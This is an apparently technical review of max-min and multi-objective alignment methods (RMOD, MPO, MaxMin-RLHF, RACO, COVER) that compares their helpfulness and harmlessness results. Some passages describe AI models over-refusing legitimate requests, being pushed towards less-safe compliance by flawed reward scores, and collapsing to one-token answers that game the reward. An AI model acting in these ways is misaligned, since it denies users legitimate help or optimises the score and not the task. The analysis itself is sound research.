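Suppose a model can answer a risky request in three ways. Refusing scores 0 for helpfulness and 4 for harmlessness, complying scores 6 and 0, and partial help scores 2 and 2. This example leaves out the KL penalty for now.

| What the developer maximises | Resulting behavior | Mean helpfulness | Mean harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | Always comply | 6 | 0 |
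| Lower of the two mean scores | Comply 40% of the time, refuse 60% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Mean of each answer's own lower score | Always help in part | 2 | 2 |

The average score is 2 for refusing, 3 for complying and 2 for partial help, so equal weights select compliance. In the max-min game, the opponent chooses a weight of 0.4 for helpfulness. Refusing and complying then have the same weighted score, $0.6 \times 4 = 0.4 \times 6 = 2.4$, and partial help has 2. Any mixture of refusing and complying maximises this weighted sum, but mean helpfulness equals mean harmlessness only when the model complies 40% of the time and refuses 60% of the time. Without a penalty, a developer who trained on the weighted sum with the right weights could therefore still end up with a model that always complies.

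Partial help never has the highest weighted score in this example, because it scores 2 for every $w$ while the better of the other two answers scores at least 2.4. A policy that complies a third of the time and refuses otherwise averages 2 for helpfulness and 2.67 for harmlessness, so it dominates partial help on mean scores.

A developer may still prefer partial help, because the mixed policy gives full assistance with a risky request 40% of the time and a user who gets a refusal can ask again. After five attempts, the chance of at least one full answer is 92%. Maximising the mean of worsts avoids this, because the lower of the two scores is 0 for both a refusal and a full answer.

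The two max-min rules select the same answer when the middle answer scores high enough. If partial help scored 2.5 on both objectives, maximising the lower mean would select it every time, while equal weights would still select compliance. If it scored above 3 on both, all three rules would select it.

### Do the weights always fall on one objective?

At the max-min solution, the opponent need not put all the weight on a single objective. It does so against any fixed policy with unequal mean scores, because the weighted score is linear in $w$ and so is lowest when one objective has all the weight. If the same were true at the solution, a max-min developer could train for one objective and ignore the other. The distinction also matters for the one-shot method, since an appendix to the one-shot paper applies it to max-min training.

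The argument fails because the policy changes with the weight. After the swap, the opponent minimises $D(w)$, which takes the policy's response into account, and this function is generally curved. For two objectives, the general formula that Huang and colleagues derive becomes

$$D''(w) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_w}(H - S)\big].$$

Unless $H-S$ is the same for all answers to a prompt, the curve bends upward and can reach its lowest point between the two ends. The three-answer example shows both outcomes. If the reference model gives each answer a third of the time, its mean scores are 2.67 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness.

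| KL penalty weight $\beta$ | Weight on helpfulness | Refuse | Comply | Partial help | Mean helpfulness | Mean harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.40 | 60% | 40% | 0% | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 45% | 30% | 25% | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 20 | 0 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 2.47 | 2.13 |

With a light penalty, both objectives get weight and their mean scores are equal. With a heavy penalty, the policy can't move far enough from the reference model to close the gap between them, so all the weight goes to harmlessness, which starts lower. The change occurs at a $\beta$ of about 9.9. The weights therefore don't always fall on one objective, though they do when the penalty is heavy or one reward model's scores are much lower than the other's.

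As a baseline, Son and colleagues built a max-min version of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer with others to the same prompt. For each prompt, their version averages each reward over the sampled answers and trains only on the objective with the lowest average. That objective can differ between prompts and can change during training if the other objective's average falls lower, so both objectives can influence the model over many updates.

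### Steering a frozen model with RMOD

Son and colleagues propose robust multi-objective decoding (RMOD), which solves the max-min game while a frozen model generates text. Their experiments use Gemma-2-2B-it, a small instruction-tuned model from Google. RMOD works on blocks of several tokens (words or fragments of words) at a time.

Reward models score finished answers, so RMOD also needs *value functions*, which predict the final scores of an unfinished answer on the assumption that the frozen model will complete it. For HH, Son and colleagues generated four answers to each training prompt and scored them with two GPT-2 reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They then trained a network to predict those scores from every partial version of each answer. Decoding repeats four steps:

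1. Sample $K$ candidate blocks of $B$ tokens from the frozen model. In the main experiment, both numbers are 16.
2. Predict the final helpfulness and harmlessness scores for each candidate.
3. Starting from equal weights, adjust them repeatedly to reduce the convex function above, which the candidates serve to estimate.
4. Append the candidate with the highest weighted prediction.

If one block is long enough to hold the whole answer, RMOD becomes a form of best-of-$K$ selection, which generates $K$ complete answers and keeps one.

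The last step departs from the theory because RMOD always takes the top candidate, whereas the exact solution is a probability distribution over blocks. In the three-answer example with $\beta = 1$, the weights are 0.36 and 0.64, so refusing has the highest weighted score (2.56, against 2.16 for complying and 2 for partial help). RMOD would therefore refuse every time and score 0 on helpfulness. Short blocks reduce this problem because RMOD recalculates the weights after each one. In one answer that Son and colleagues trace, truthfulness has a large weight in the first two blocks, and safety gains weight in the last two.

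#### The trade-off parameter

RMOD's trade-off parameter $\lambda$ multiplies the rewards instead of the penalty, so it corresponds to $1/\beta$. Son and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 10 on HH. At low values, the weights stayed close to equal and RMOD behaved much like *uniform decoding*, which uses the same procedure with fixed equal weights. At high values, the weight concentrated on harmlessness, which had the lower score.

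They explain this as a property of the optimal weights, but the exact solution can do the opposite. When $\lambda$ is very small, the policy stays close to the reference model, and the opponent puts all the weight on whichever score is lower for that model, as in the last row of the table above, where $\lambda$ is 0.05. The near-equal weights in the experiment probably come from the search in step 3, which starts from equal weights, takes a limited number of steps and scales each step by $\lambda$. With a small $\lambda$, the search stops near its starting point, so in practice $\lambda$ partly controls how far it gets.

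#### Results on HH

Son and colleagues had GPT-4o score each answer separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. A method wins on a prompt if the lower of its two scores is strictly higher than the lower of the frozen model's two scores. The table also gives the worst-objective reward according to the GPT-2 reward models, and the KL divergence from the frozen model. For RMOD and uniform decoding, these divergences are upper bounds.

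| Method | Worst-objective reward | Win rate (GPT-4o) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMOD | 1.27 | 59.1% | at most 27.7 |
| Distilled RMOD | 1.00 | 57.9% | 8.5 |
| Uniform decoding | 1.12 | 57.6% | at most 28.1 |
| GRPO on the average reward | 0.78 | 54.6% | 336.1 |
| DPO on the average reward | 0.39 | 52.8% | 0.6 |

Only the comparison between RMOD and uniform decoding tests max-min weights, because the two methods otherwise work in the same way. RMOD's win rate is 1.5 percentage points higher. GPT-4o judged responses to 1,024 prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the difference between them would have a standard error of about 2.2 points if the two samples were independent. The published win rates therefore don't show that max-min weights beat equal weights. A paired test might be more sensitive, since both methods answered the same prompts,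 but it would need the result for every prompt.

When scored by the GPT-2 reward models, RMOD has a higher worst-objective reward than uniform decoding with 2, 4, 8 and 16 candidates, for both 16-token and 256-token blocks. However, the value functions learned to predict these models' scores, so the results mainly show that RMOD raises the reward it was designed to raise. The difference is much smaller when measured by an independent judge.

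The side-by-side answers in the paper don't isolate the effect of the weights either. When a user asks the model about the ugliest part of its body, uniform decoding scores −0.35 for helpfulness and 1.88 for harmlessness, while RMOD scores 1.15 and 1.41. RMOD has not only the higher worst score but also the higher average, 1.28 against 0.77. Uniform decoding is meant to maximise this average but missed the better answer, perhaps because the value functions mispredicted or because the better blocks weren't among its candidates.

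#### Choosing whole answers by their own minimum

Son and colleagues also ran a test without value functions. They generated several complete answers per prompt, scored them with the reward models and kept the best one under each of four rules. GPT-4o then judged the chosen answers as before.

| Rule for choosing | 2 answers | 4 answers | 8 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-objective score | 53.5% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 52.6% |
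| Highest average score | 54.2% | 54.4% | 56.3% | 57.0% |
| Highest helpfulness | 54.9% | 58.2% | 57.4% | 58.5% |
| Highest harmlessness | 52.3% | 52.7% | 51.6% | 51.1% |

Choosing by the worst-objective score did worse than choosing by the average for every number of answers, even though the win rate compares each answer's lower score. With 16 answers, the difference is 4.4 points, about twice its standard error if the samples are treated as independent. The rule that ignores harmlessness did best throughout and came within a point of RMOD. Son and colleagues blame the harmlessness reward model, because selecting from more answers turns up more that the model overrates. On HH, the harmlessness reward also tends to be the lower of the two, so the model's errors affect which answer is chosen by the worst-objective score.

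#### More objectives and the cost of decoding

Son and colleagues used five objectives on UltraFeedback and standardised the rewards. Uniform decoding raised the other objectives but reduced safety, the weakest, while RMOD improved safety with smaller losses on the others. When they removed safety, RMOD beat uniform decoding on all four remaining objectives, and so on their average. The exact game can't produce that result at equal KL divergence, because equal weights then give the highest possible average. Part of RMOD's advantage must therefore come from moving further from the frozen model or from the approximations in block-wise decoding.

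The RMOD experiments also tested up to ten objectives, such as autonomy, compassion and respect, on one-sentence comments about everyday situations. RMOD kept a higher worst-objective reward than uniform decoding, but the reward fell for both as the number of objectives grew. This is expected for RMOD because each new objective gives the opponent in the game another option, which can lower but never raise the best value a policy can reach.

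RMOD takes 3.28 seconds to generate 100 tokens, compared with 3.14 for ordinary controlled decoding and 0.32 for the frozen model alone. Most of the extra time therefore goes to generating and scoring candidates, and very little to finding the weights. To avoid this delay, Son and colleagues fine-tuned the model on RMOD's answers to 16,000 prompts. The distilled model runs at the frozen model's speed, and its win rate of 57.9% is indistinguishable from those of RMOD and uniform decoding.

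### MaxMin-RLHF and mixing trained policies

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies the game to groups of people. Each group has its own preferences and its own reward model, and the policy maximises the expected reward of the worst-served group, minus the KL penalty. The mathematics is the same as for objectives, but the moral case for protecting the worst-off does apply here, because the groups are people. The method needs some information about the groups that made the comparisons, so Son and colleagues didn't treat it as directly comparable with RMOD.

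Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, do compare it with their own method, using objectives instead of groups. MPO (mixing preference optimization) starts from one trained policy per objective, here called a specialist, and combines them without further reinforcement learning. For specialists $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$, the combined policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \prod_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(y \mid x)^{w_k}.$$

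This is again the weighted-sum solution, because a specialist's log-probability contains its reward. A weighted sum of log-probabilities therefore acts as a weighted sum of rewards. MPO finds the weights by sampling answers from the reference model and minimising $\mathbb{E}_x[\log \sum_y \prod_k \pi_k(y \mid x)^{w_k}]$.

#### What "worst" means in MPO

Wang and colleagues warn that if one reward is lower than the others for every answer, it will largely determine the max-min policy. They therefore replace each reward with

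$$\tilde r_k(x,y) = r_k(x,y) - \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r_k(x,y')/\beta}\big] = \beta \log \frac{\pi_k(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

This removes the arbitrary constant for each prompt. It also changes what the policy maximises. Substituting the right-hand side into the game gives, for each objective,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde r_k] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k).$$

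In MPO, the worst objective is the one whose specialist differs most from the combined policy. MPO therefore minimises the combined policy's largest divergence from any specialist. This is a reasonable compromise, but it doesn't guarantee acceptable harmlessness, because the result depends on how far training moved each specialist.

With two different specialists, this normalisation also rules out putting all the weight on one. The combined policy would then match that specialist and differ only from the other, so shifting some weight to the other would reduce the larger divergence. In an experiment on positive and concise movie reviews, the weight on positive sentiment settled at 0.386. The weight is again split between objectives, but here the normalisation guarantees it. Wang and colleagues also tried six fixed weights from 0 to 1, and none did better on the max-min objective. With three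 objectives, one can still get no weight. In their main experiment with the lighter penalty, the weight on humor was almost zero, probably because the reward model already scored the harmlessness specialist as humorous enough.

#### Minimum win rates

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and three objectives: helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. The baselines were MaxMin-RLHF with three standardised reward models, and Reward Soups, which averages the specialist models' parameters with equal weights. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compared each method's answers with the reference model's, and the win rates exclude ties. The means in the table average the three published rates.

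| $\beta$ | Method | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | MPO | 46.3% | 53.1% | 54.1% | 51.2% | 46.3% |
| | Reward Soups | 44.8% | 59.4% | 56.4% | 53.5% | 44.8% |
| | MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6% | 56.1% | 51.4% | 50.7% | 44.6% |
| 0.5 | MPO | 54.9% | 53.1% | 57.1% | 55.0% | 53.1% |
| | Reward Soups | 51.9% | 53.7% | 50.0% | 51.9% | 50.0% |
| | MaxMin-RLHF | 46.1% | 53.8% | 54.8% | 51.6% | 46.1% |

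MPO has the highest minimum at both penalties. At $\beta = 0.1$, its minimum is 1.5 points higher than that of Reward Soups, but its mean is 2.4 points lower. All three methods have helpfulness win rates below 50% at that penalty, so even MPO's model is less helpful than the one it started from. At $\beta = 0.5$, MPO has both the highest mean and the highest minimum, and it is the only method to beat the reference model on every objective.

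MaxMin-RLHF has the lowest minimum in both halves of the table, although it trains directly to maximise the lowest standardised reward. One possible reason is that the GPT judges score a different objective lowest than the reward models do. Also, MPO's specialists learned from labeled comparisons through DPO, while MaxMin-RLHF used ready-made reward models and reinforcement learning. Reward Soups is closer to MPO, but it averages parameters instead of log-probabilities. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the choice of weights. The cleanest test would compare MPO with an equal-weight mixture of the same specialists, scored by the same judges.

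Wang and colleagues also removed one specialist at a time at $\beta = 0.5$. In every case the reward for the missing objective fell below the reference model's, to −0.11 standard deviations for helpfulness, −0.02 for harmlessness and −0.10 for humor. With all three specialists, the rewards were 0.05, 0.18 and 0.19. However, keeping all the specialists requires the developer to hold several models in memory.

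### Protecting the worst objective at each training step

A different family of methods applies the max-min idea to a single update of the model's parameters. Let $g_H$ and $g_S$ be the gradients of the helpfulness and harmlessness losses. A small step against a direction $u$ reduces the helpfulness loss in proportion to $g_H \cdot u$ and the harmlessness loss in proportion to $g_S \cdot u$. Ordinary weighted training steps against $g_0 = w_H g_H + w_S g_S$, which can increase one of the losses.

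*Conflict-averse gradient descent*, or CAGrad, looks for a direction near $g_0$ that maximises the smaller of the two improvements:

$$\max_u\ \min\big(g_H \cdot u,\ g_S \cdot u\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|u - g_0\| \le c\,\|g_0\|.$$

The constant $c$, between 0 and 1, limits how far the update can move from the weighted gradient. Weights chosen by an opponent also solve this problem, but they apply to only one step.

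If the gradient is $(4, 0)$ for helpfulness and $(-1, 1)$ for harmlessness, their equally weighted average is $(1.5, 0.5)$. A step along this average improves helpfulness by 6 units and worsens harmlessness by 1. With $c = 0.5$, CAGrad changes the direction to about $(0.94, 1.06)$, which improves helpfulness by 3.76 and harmlessness by 0.12. This avoids the loss on harmlessness but reduces the helpfulness gain by more than a third.

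*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this to DPO, with one loss for the helpfulness labels and another for the harmlessness labels. Its method, RACO, caps the opponent's weight on each objective at the weight the developer gave it. Without the cap, the correction can favor the objective the developer cares about less. In a test on summaries with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, plain CAGrad put a large correction weight on the second objective, and capping that weight improved the validation results for both objectives.

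RACO's guarantee is weaker than that of max-min training. Chen and colleagues prove that any point where RACO settles is a stationary point of the developer's weighted loss, meaning that the loss has zero gradient there. Ordinary weighted training aims for the same condition. RACO can settle at a different stationary point when a neural network has many. However, its protection applies only to the direction of each step, and the proof does not rule out a low final score for harmlessness.

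#### Results for safety

Chen and colleagues trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B on helpfulness and harmlessness labels from BeaverTails. They compared RACO with a plain weighted sum of the DPO losses and with AMoPO, another method that trains on several preference losses without separate reward models. GPT-5.1, instructed to put harmlessness first, chose the better answer.

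| Weight on helpfulness | Lowest RACO win rate | Highest RACO win rate | Comparisons above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47.00% | 71.08% | 5 of 8 |
| 0.8 | 53.01% | 76.51% | 8 of 8 |

RACO won all eight comparisons when helpfulness had most of the weight. A method that protects the neglected objective should have its greatest advantage there, especially with a judge that puts harmlessness first. With equal weights, the results were mixed. The percentages are consistent with 166 judgments per comparison, which would give a standard error of about 4 points, so several of the narrower results could be due to chance.

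When harmlessness had most of the weight, RACO scored slightly lower on harmlessness than some baselines and much higher on helpfulness. This tradeoff counts against RACO under the judge's instructions, which also make the win rate a poor measure of the worst objective because a useless answer can win on harmlessness.

The same pattern appeared in an experiment on the quality and brevity of summaries, where a different summary won on each objective in 60% of the 92,858 training pairs. With unequal weights, both baselines generally improved the objective with more weight and worsened the other, while RACO improved both. These results were measured on held-out comparisons without a reward model or a GPT judge, so they are better evidence that correcting the gradients can help the neglected objective.

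## When does the worst-objective score mislead?

The worst-objective score depends only on the lowest number, so it misleads whenever that number is low for a reason unrelated to quality. Several of the scored answers that Vu and colleagues print from the policies in their labeling study show how this happens.

### Refusals that differ in wording

Four Gemma policies, each trained on labels chosen by a different method, answered a request for a senator's home address. Three refused and ended their responses with the same sentence. The fourth gave a purported address.

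| Labels chosen by | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average | Worst objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGC-DPO | −0.46 | 15.13 | 7.34 | −0.46 |
| Random | 1.23 | 12.19 | 6.71 | 1.23 |
| APO | 1.48 | 9.50 | 5.49 | 1.48 |
| ActiveDPO (gives an address) | 9.63 | −30.25 | −10.31 | −30.25 |

Both scores put the disclosure last, but they rank the three refusals in opposite order. The user gets much the same answer from each refusal, so the rankings don't reflect a choice between safety and helpfulness. Vu and colleagues attribute the difference between Random's refusal and APO's to phrasing. The average's order is no more meaningful than the worst-objective score's. It follows the harmlessness model because that model's scores for the three refusals vary by 5.63 points, while the helpfulness scores vary by only 1.94.

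Vu and colleagues give four examples of conflicting pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. They call two informative because the answers differ in substance, and two uninformative because both answers are refusals of the same kind. The average and the worst-objective score agree on both informative pairs and disagree on both uninformative ones. Four hand-picked pairs can't show how often the scores disagree, but the pattern makes sense. The scores can rank a pair differently only when the two answers have close averages, and near-identical refusals tend to.

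### An invented history of Silk Road

The second example is a factual question, "What is Silk Road on The Dark Web?"

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average | Worst objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A black market on the Tor network, launched in 2011 (correct) | 20.75 | −9.62 | 5.57 | −9.62 |
| A "legal marketplace" dating from 2001 | 20.25 | −12.19 | 4.03 | −12.19 |
| Created in 2001, with invented founders | 15.19 | −7.41 | 3.89 | −7.41 |

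Harmlessness is the lower score for all three answers, so the worst-objective score is the harmlessness score. The answer with invented founders ranks first, 2.21 points ahead of the correct one. The correct answer scores 5.56 points higher on helpfulness, but this doesn't affect the worst-objective score. Averaging the two objectives puts the correct answer ahead by $(5.56 - 2.21)/2 = 1.68$.

The average score ranks the correct answer first, but neither reward model reliably detects factual errors. The helpfulness model gave 20.25 to the answer that called a black market legal, only half a point less than it gave the correct answer.

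The PKU-SafeRLHF examples include 22 different answers. Helpfulness is the lower score in all 18 that decline or redirect the request, and harmlessness is the lower score in the four that answer it. The worst-objective score therefore ranks the 18 by helpfulness alone and the four by harmlessness alone, rather than balancing the two qualities.

### Noise lowers the minimum

Every reward model makes errors. Suppose an answer is equally good on both objectives, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Over many such answers, the errors cancel out in the average score, but they make the worst-objective score too low on average, because it always takes the lower of the two scores.

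The identity $W = A - G/2$ gives the size of this bias. The difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, and a normal variable with mean zero has an average absolute value of $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation. Half the expected gap is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\sqrt{2}\,\sigma\cdot\sqrt{2/\pi} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.56\,\sigma.$$

The bias grows with the number of objectives:

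| Equally good objectives | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average shortfall of the lowest score, in standard deviations | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.54 |

The figure for three also appears in work on the mirror-image problem, in which people choose the option with the highest estimated value. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that they should expect disappointment, because the highest estimate tends to be too high. With three equally good options, it is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With 30 options, the error is about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

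A model that truly scores 5 on every objective, measured with errors of standard deviation 1, will have an average worst-objective score of 4.44 on two objectives and 3.46 on ten. Worst-objective scores from tests with different numbers of objectives are therefore not comparable. Adding objectives to a test will lower the score even if the model has no weakness on the new ones. This may explain part of the decline Son and colleagues saw as they increased the number of objectives to ten.

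With the same number of objectives, noise can still change the ranking, because the bias shrinks as the true scores move apart. For two objectives, it falls from 0.56 to 0.20 when the true scores are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.05 when they are two apart. (The optimizer's curse fades in the same way, but more slowly than its discoverers first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* the original paper, raised the figure for three options one standard deviation apart from 0.22 to 0.54.)

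Noise therefore penalises balanced models, which the worst-objective score is supposed to reward. Suppose model P's true scores are 5 and 5, and model Q's are 4.7 and 8. With errors of standard deviation 1, P's measured minimum averages 4.44 and Q's averages about 4.70, so Q tends to look better on its weaker objective even though P's true minimum is higher.

The size of the bias depends on whether the developer takes the minimum before or after averaging over prompts. In the worst of means, averaging over 1,000 prompts first reduces independent errors by a factor of about 32, which leaves a bias of $0.02\,\sigma$. The mean of worsts takes the minimum on each prompt, so the bias stays at $0.56\,\sigma$ however many prompts the test has. In either form, adding prompts doesn't remove errors that recur across prompts, such as when a reward model overrates a certain phrase.

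*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommends a Bayesian correction, which moves each estimate towards a prior expectation before comparing them. Noisier estimates move further. If true scores vary between answers as much as the errors do, each score should move halfway to the mean. A noisy reward model would then supply the minimum less often, but the developer has to know how large its errors are.

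### When one objective is always the lowest

As with the chef's email about salt, the worst-objective score ranks every HelpSteer answer that Vu and colleagues print by complexity alone. Another prompt asks for a list of a company's management and employees, with one entry for each person. OGC-DPO's answer follows this format and has the highest average score, 62.9. ActiveDPO's answer groups people together and averages 62.4, and Random's averages 61.5. Their complexity scores are 45.9, 48.6 and 49.4, so the worst-objective score reverses the ranking. A developer who trained for the worst objective here would be rewarding complexity that no one had requested.

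An objective with scores near its ceiling has the opposite problem. It is never the lowest, so it never affects the worst-objective score. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, trained a small model on PKU-SafeRLHF with rewards between 0 and 1. Their harmlessness reward was 1 minus the highest probability that a toxicity classifier gave to any toxic label. The classifier detects toxic language, not dangerous assistance, so politely worded instructions for a crime could score close to 1. The harmlessness score started at 0.999 and stayed there.

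The stand-in for helpfulness, a word count capped at 120 words, started at 0.390 and reached 0.717 under equal weights. The worst-objective score, which is the minimum of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, is just this word-count score. At the end of training, harmlessness could have fallen by more than a quarter before the worst-objective score changed. Standardising the scores would not help much, since dividing by a tiny standard deviation mainly magnifies noise.

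### How objectives interfere during training

This harmlessness score was a small part of the study. Lu and Jiang mainly investigated *cross-objective interference*, in which training improves some objectives while others get worse. They tested nine existing ways of combining objectives, plus one of their own, on mathematics, coding, summarising and other tasks. They counted interference when an objective fell from its peak by more than both noise and 15% of its range while another improved.

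On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the rewards were accuracy, clarity and conciseness. Interference occurred in 19 of 30 runs and always harmed accuracy. Eighteen of those 19 runs used one of two Qwen2.5 models. On a Qwen3 model with the same training procedure, only equal weighting caused interference. The outcome therefore depends at least as much on the model as on the rule for combining rewards.

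To check whether reinforcement learning was simply unstable, they also trained one Qwen2.5 model on each objective alone:

| Trained on | Accuracy | Clarity | Conciseness | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.893 | 0.597 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.948 | 0.007 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.992 | 0.969 | 113 |

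Accuracy fell by 0.059 from its peak when trained alone and by 0.141 when trained with the others, so most of the decline came from combining the objectives. If the same objective always scores lowest, max-min training amounts to training on that objective alone, and the first three rows show what that can do. The model would still become clearer if that objective were accuracy, but would produce two-token answers if it were conciseness.

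Lu and Jiang explain interference with a *covariance law*. Let $s$ be the combined score of an answer and $r_m$ its reward on objective $m$. A small training step of size $\eta$ with a KL penalty multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\eta s}$ and rescales. To first order, this is the same as multiplying by $1 + \eta(s - \bar s)$, where $\bar s$ is the mean score for the prompt. The expected reward on objective $m$ therefore changes by

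$$\Delta r_m \approx \eta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s)\big].$$

An objective improves if answers with a high combined score $s$ also tend to score high on that objective. The law applies to any rule that gives each answer one score, including taking the minimum. If harmlessness is always the lower score, $s$ equals harmlessness, and helpfulness rises or falls according to its covariance with harmlessness. On dialogue, where Lee and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between the two, helpfulness would usually fall.

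The law describes one training step, so it doesn't predict every decline. On IFEval, which tests whether answers meet checkable instructions, the covariance for helpfulness was negative on 42% of prompts, and helpfulness declined slightly. But accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 0.50 to 0.36 even though its covariance was almost never negative. Lu and Jiang also analyze when training as a whole can stall, but calculating the constants in that analysis would take too much compute for modern language models.

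One of the nine methods, smooth Tchebycheff scalarization, is a softened form of max-min training. It shifts weight towards the objectives furthest below the best reward seen so far. This is meant to protect the weakest objective, but on IFEval the method collapsed to one-token answers, scoring 0.000 for helpfulness, 0.241 for following the instructions and 1.000 for conciseness. Equal weights gave 0.715, 0.693 and 0.904. The covariance law may explain why the smooth method couldn't recover. When all sampled answers are one token long, their helpfulness scores hardly differ, so the covariance is close to zero and extra weight on helpfulness has almost no effect. On MATH-500, the method's final accuracy on one Qwen2.5 model was higher than with equal weights, but its answers were much longer.

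Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, raises an objective's weight when its covariance falls below a target. In its strongest setting on MATH-500, final accuracy rose from 0.358 to 0.435, while conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. On PKU-SafeRLHF, COVER raised the weight on harmlessness at every step, from a third of the total to about 71%. Harmlessness stayed at 0.999, so the minimum would have ignored it. Neither approach can correct for a score that fails to detect the relevant harm.

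### A good refusal looks unhelpful

The worst-objective score treats low helpfulness the same as low harmlessness. That makes sense for an innocent question, where a refusal helps nobody. But if helpfulness means doing what the user asked, a good refusal of a plainly harmful request scores low on helpfulness. The only way to raise the worst-objective score is then to make the response more helpful, even if that makes it much less safe.

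In the phishing example, the refusal with a warning scored −5.06 for helpfulness and 18.50 for harmlessness. A hypothetical answer that gives away some usable advice and scores −5.00 for helpfulness and −4.99 for harmlessness would have a higher worst-objective score, although the cost model would class it as unsafe. The refusal has a much higher average, 6.72 compared with −5.00. The worst-objective score, which people adopt to stop helpfulness from hiding harm, can therefore be more permissive than the average.

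The pressure can also run the other way and cause *over-refusal*, which means declining requests that deserve an answer. Suppose a policy had refused the Silk Road question and received the same scores as OGC-DPO's refusal to give the address. Its worst-objective score would be −0.46, against −9.62 for the correct description. The average would also favor the refusal, 7.34 to 5.57, so in this case neither rule makes up for the harmlessness model's mistake. (Scores for different prompts aren't strictly comparable, so this is only an illustration.)

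Defenders of the worst-objective score can reply that a policy can do more than comply or only refuse. It can decline and offer something useful instead. Vu and colleagues print five harmful requests for which OGC-DPO's policy offered a safe alternative and Random's only refused. The table compares the alternative's scores with the refusal's.

| Request | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Worst objective, refusal | Worst objective, alternative |
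|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve a phishing website | +16.87 | −6.19 | −5.06 | 11.81 |
| Manipulate people psychologically | +13.03 | −1.12 | −6.06 | 6.97 |
| Incite attacks on a rival party | +10.68 | −3.06 | −3.59 | 7.09 |
| Manipulate people emotionally | +8.72 | −6.43 | −3.88 | 4.84 |
| Get personal data from social media | +6.58 | −4.13 | −6.72 | −0.14 |

In every example, the alternative gains more helpfulness than it loses in harmlessness, so both the average and the worst-objective score rank it first. This is a good reply when such an answer exists, but these are showcase examples and don't show how often a policy will produce one.

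The worst-objective score can still reward trading harmlessness for helpfulness after the model reaches the safe alternative. For the phishing request, the alternative's two scores are only 0.50 apart, which leaves little room for such a trade. For the social media request, the alternative scores −0.14 for helpfulness and 16.25 for harmlessness, so a slightly more helpful answer would rank higher even if its harmlessness score were 16 points lower.

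Developers can reduce the problem by changing what they count as helpful. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. Under its helpfulness reward, an answer can score high either for direct help, which carries out the task, or for indirect help, which includes a well-explained refusal and relevant alternatives. A good refusal therefore no longer has to score low on helpfulness, so using the worst-objective score would push the model less towards compliance.

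They compared two models that were meant to differ only in their safety training. The model trained in the new way was safer on dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful purposes, and about as safe on benign and malicious ones. They also found it more helpful. They reported helpfulness separately for each kind of request and only for safe answers, so correctly refusing a malicious request does not lower the score for benign ones. More recently, *ALTSTEER* (2026) took a narrower approach, keeping the boundary between answering and refusing but making refusals more explanatory and constructive.

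Sometimes a model has no useful safe alternative to offer. OpenAI's policy tells its models to disengage politely if a user states a clear intent to cause harm, such as blowing up a building, even if they could otherwise have given the information. A user may also reject the safe alternative and repeat the request. In both cases a short refusal is the right answer, but a helpfulness model that measures progress on the task will give it a low score. The worst-objective score then rewards the model being trained for continuing to engage.

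### Ties, wasted gains and leximin

Suppose two answers both score 5 for helpfulness, but one scores 5 for harmlessness and the other 12. The second answer is equally helpful and more harmless, yet both have a worst-objective score of 5 because the extra 7 points for harmlessness don't affect it.

Leximin, a rule that d'Aspremont and Gevers derived for people's utilities, fixes this by comparing the next-lowest scores when the lowest scores tie, so here 12 beats 5. An answer that Pareto-dominates another always ranks higher under leximin because, when each answer's scores are sorted from lowest to highest, every one of its scores is at least as high as the other's score in the same position, and at least one is higher.

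This repair matters most when scores are coarse. Lu and Jiang's three MATH-500 rewards are each either 0 or 1, so a correct, clear answer that is too long has a minimum of 0, the same as an answer that fails on everything. Before training, their Qwen2.5 base model got 2% of test answers right, so a reward equal to the minimum would have been 0 for at least 98% of such answers, leaving the model little to learn from. Leximin distinguishes between partial successes, but when every score is 0 or 1, it ranks answers by their number of ones, which gives the same order as the average.

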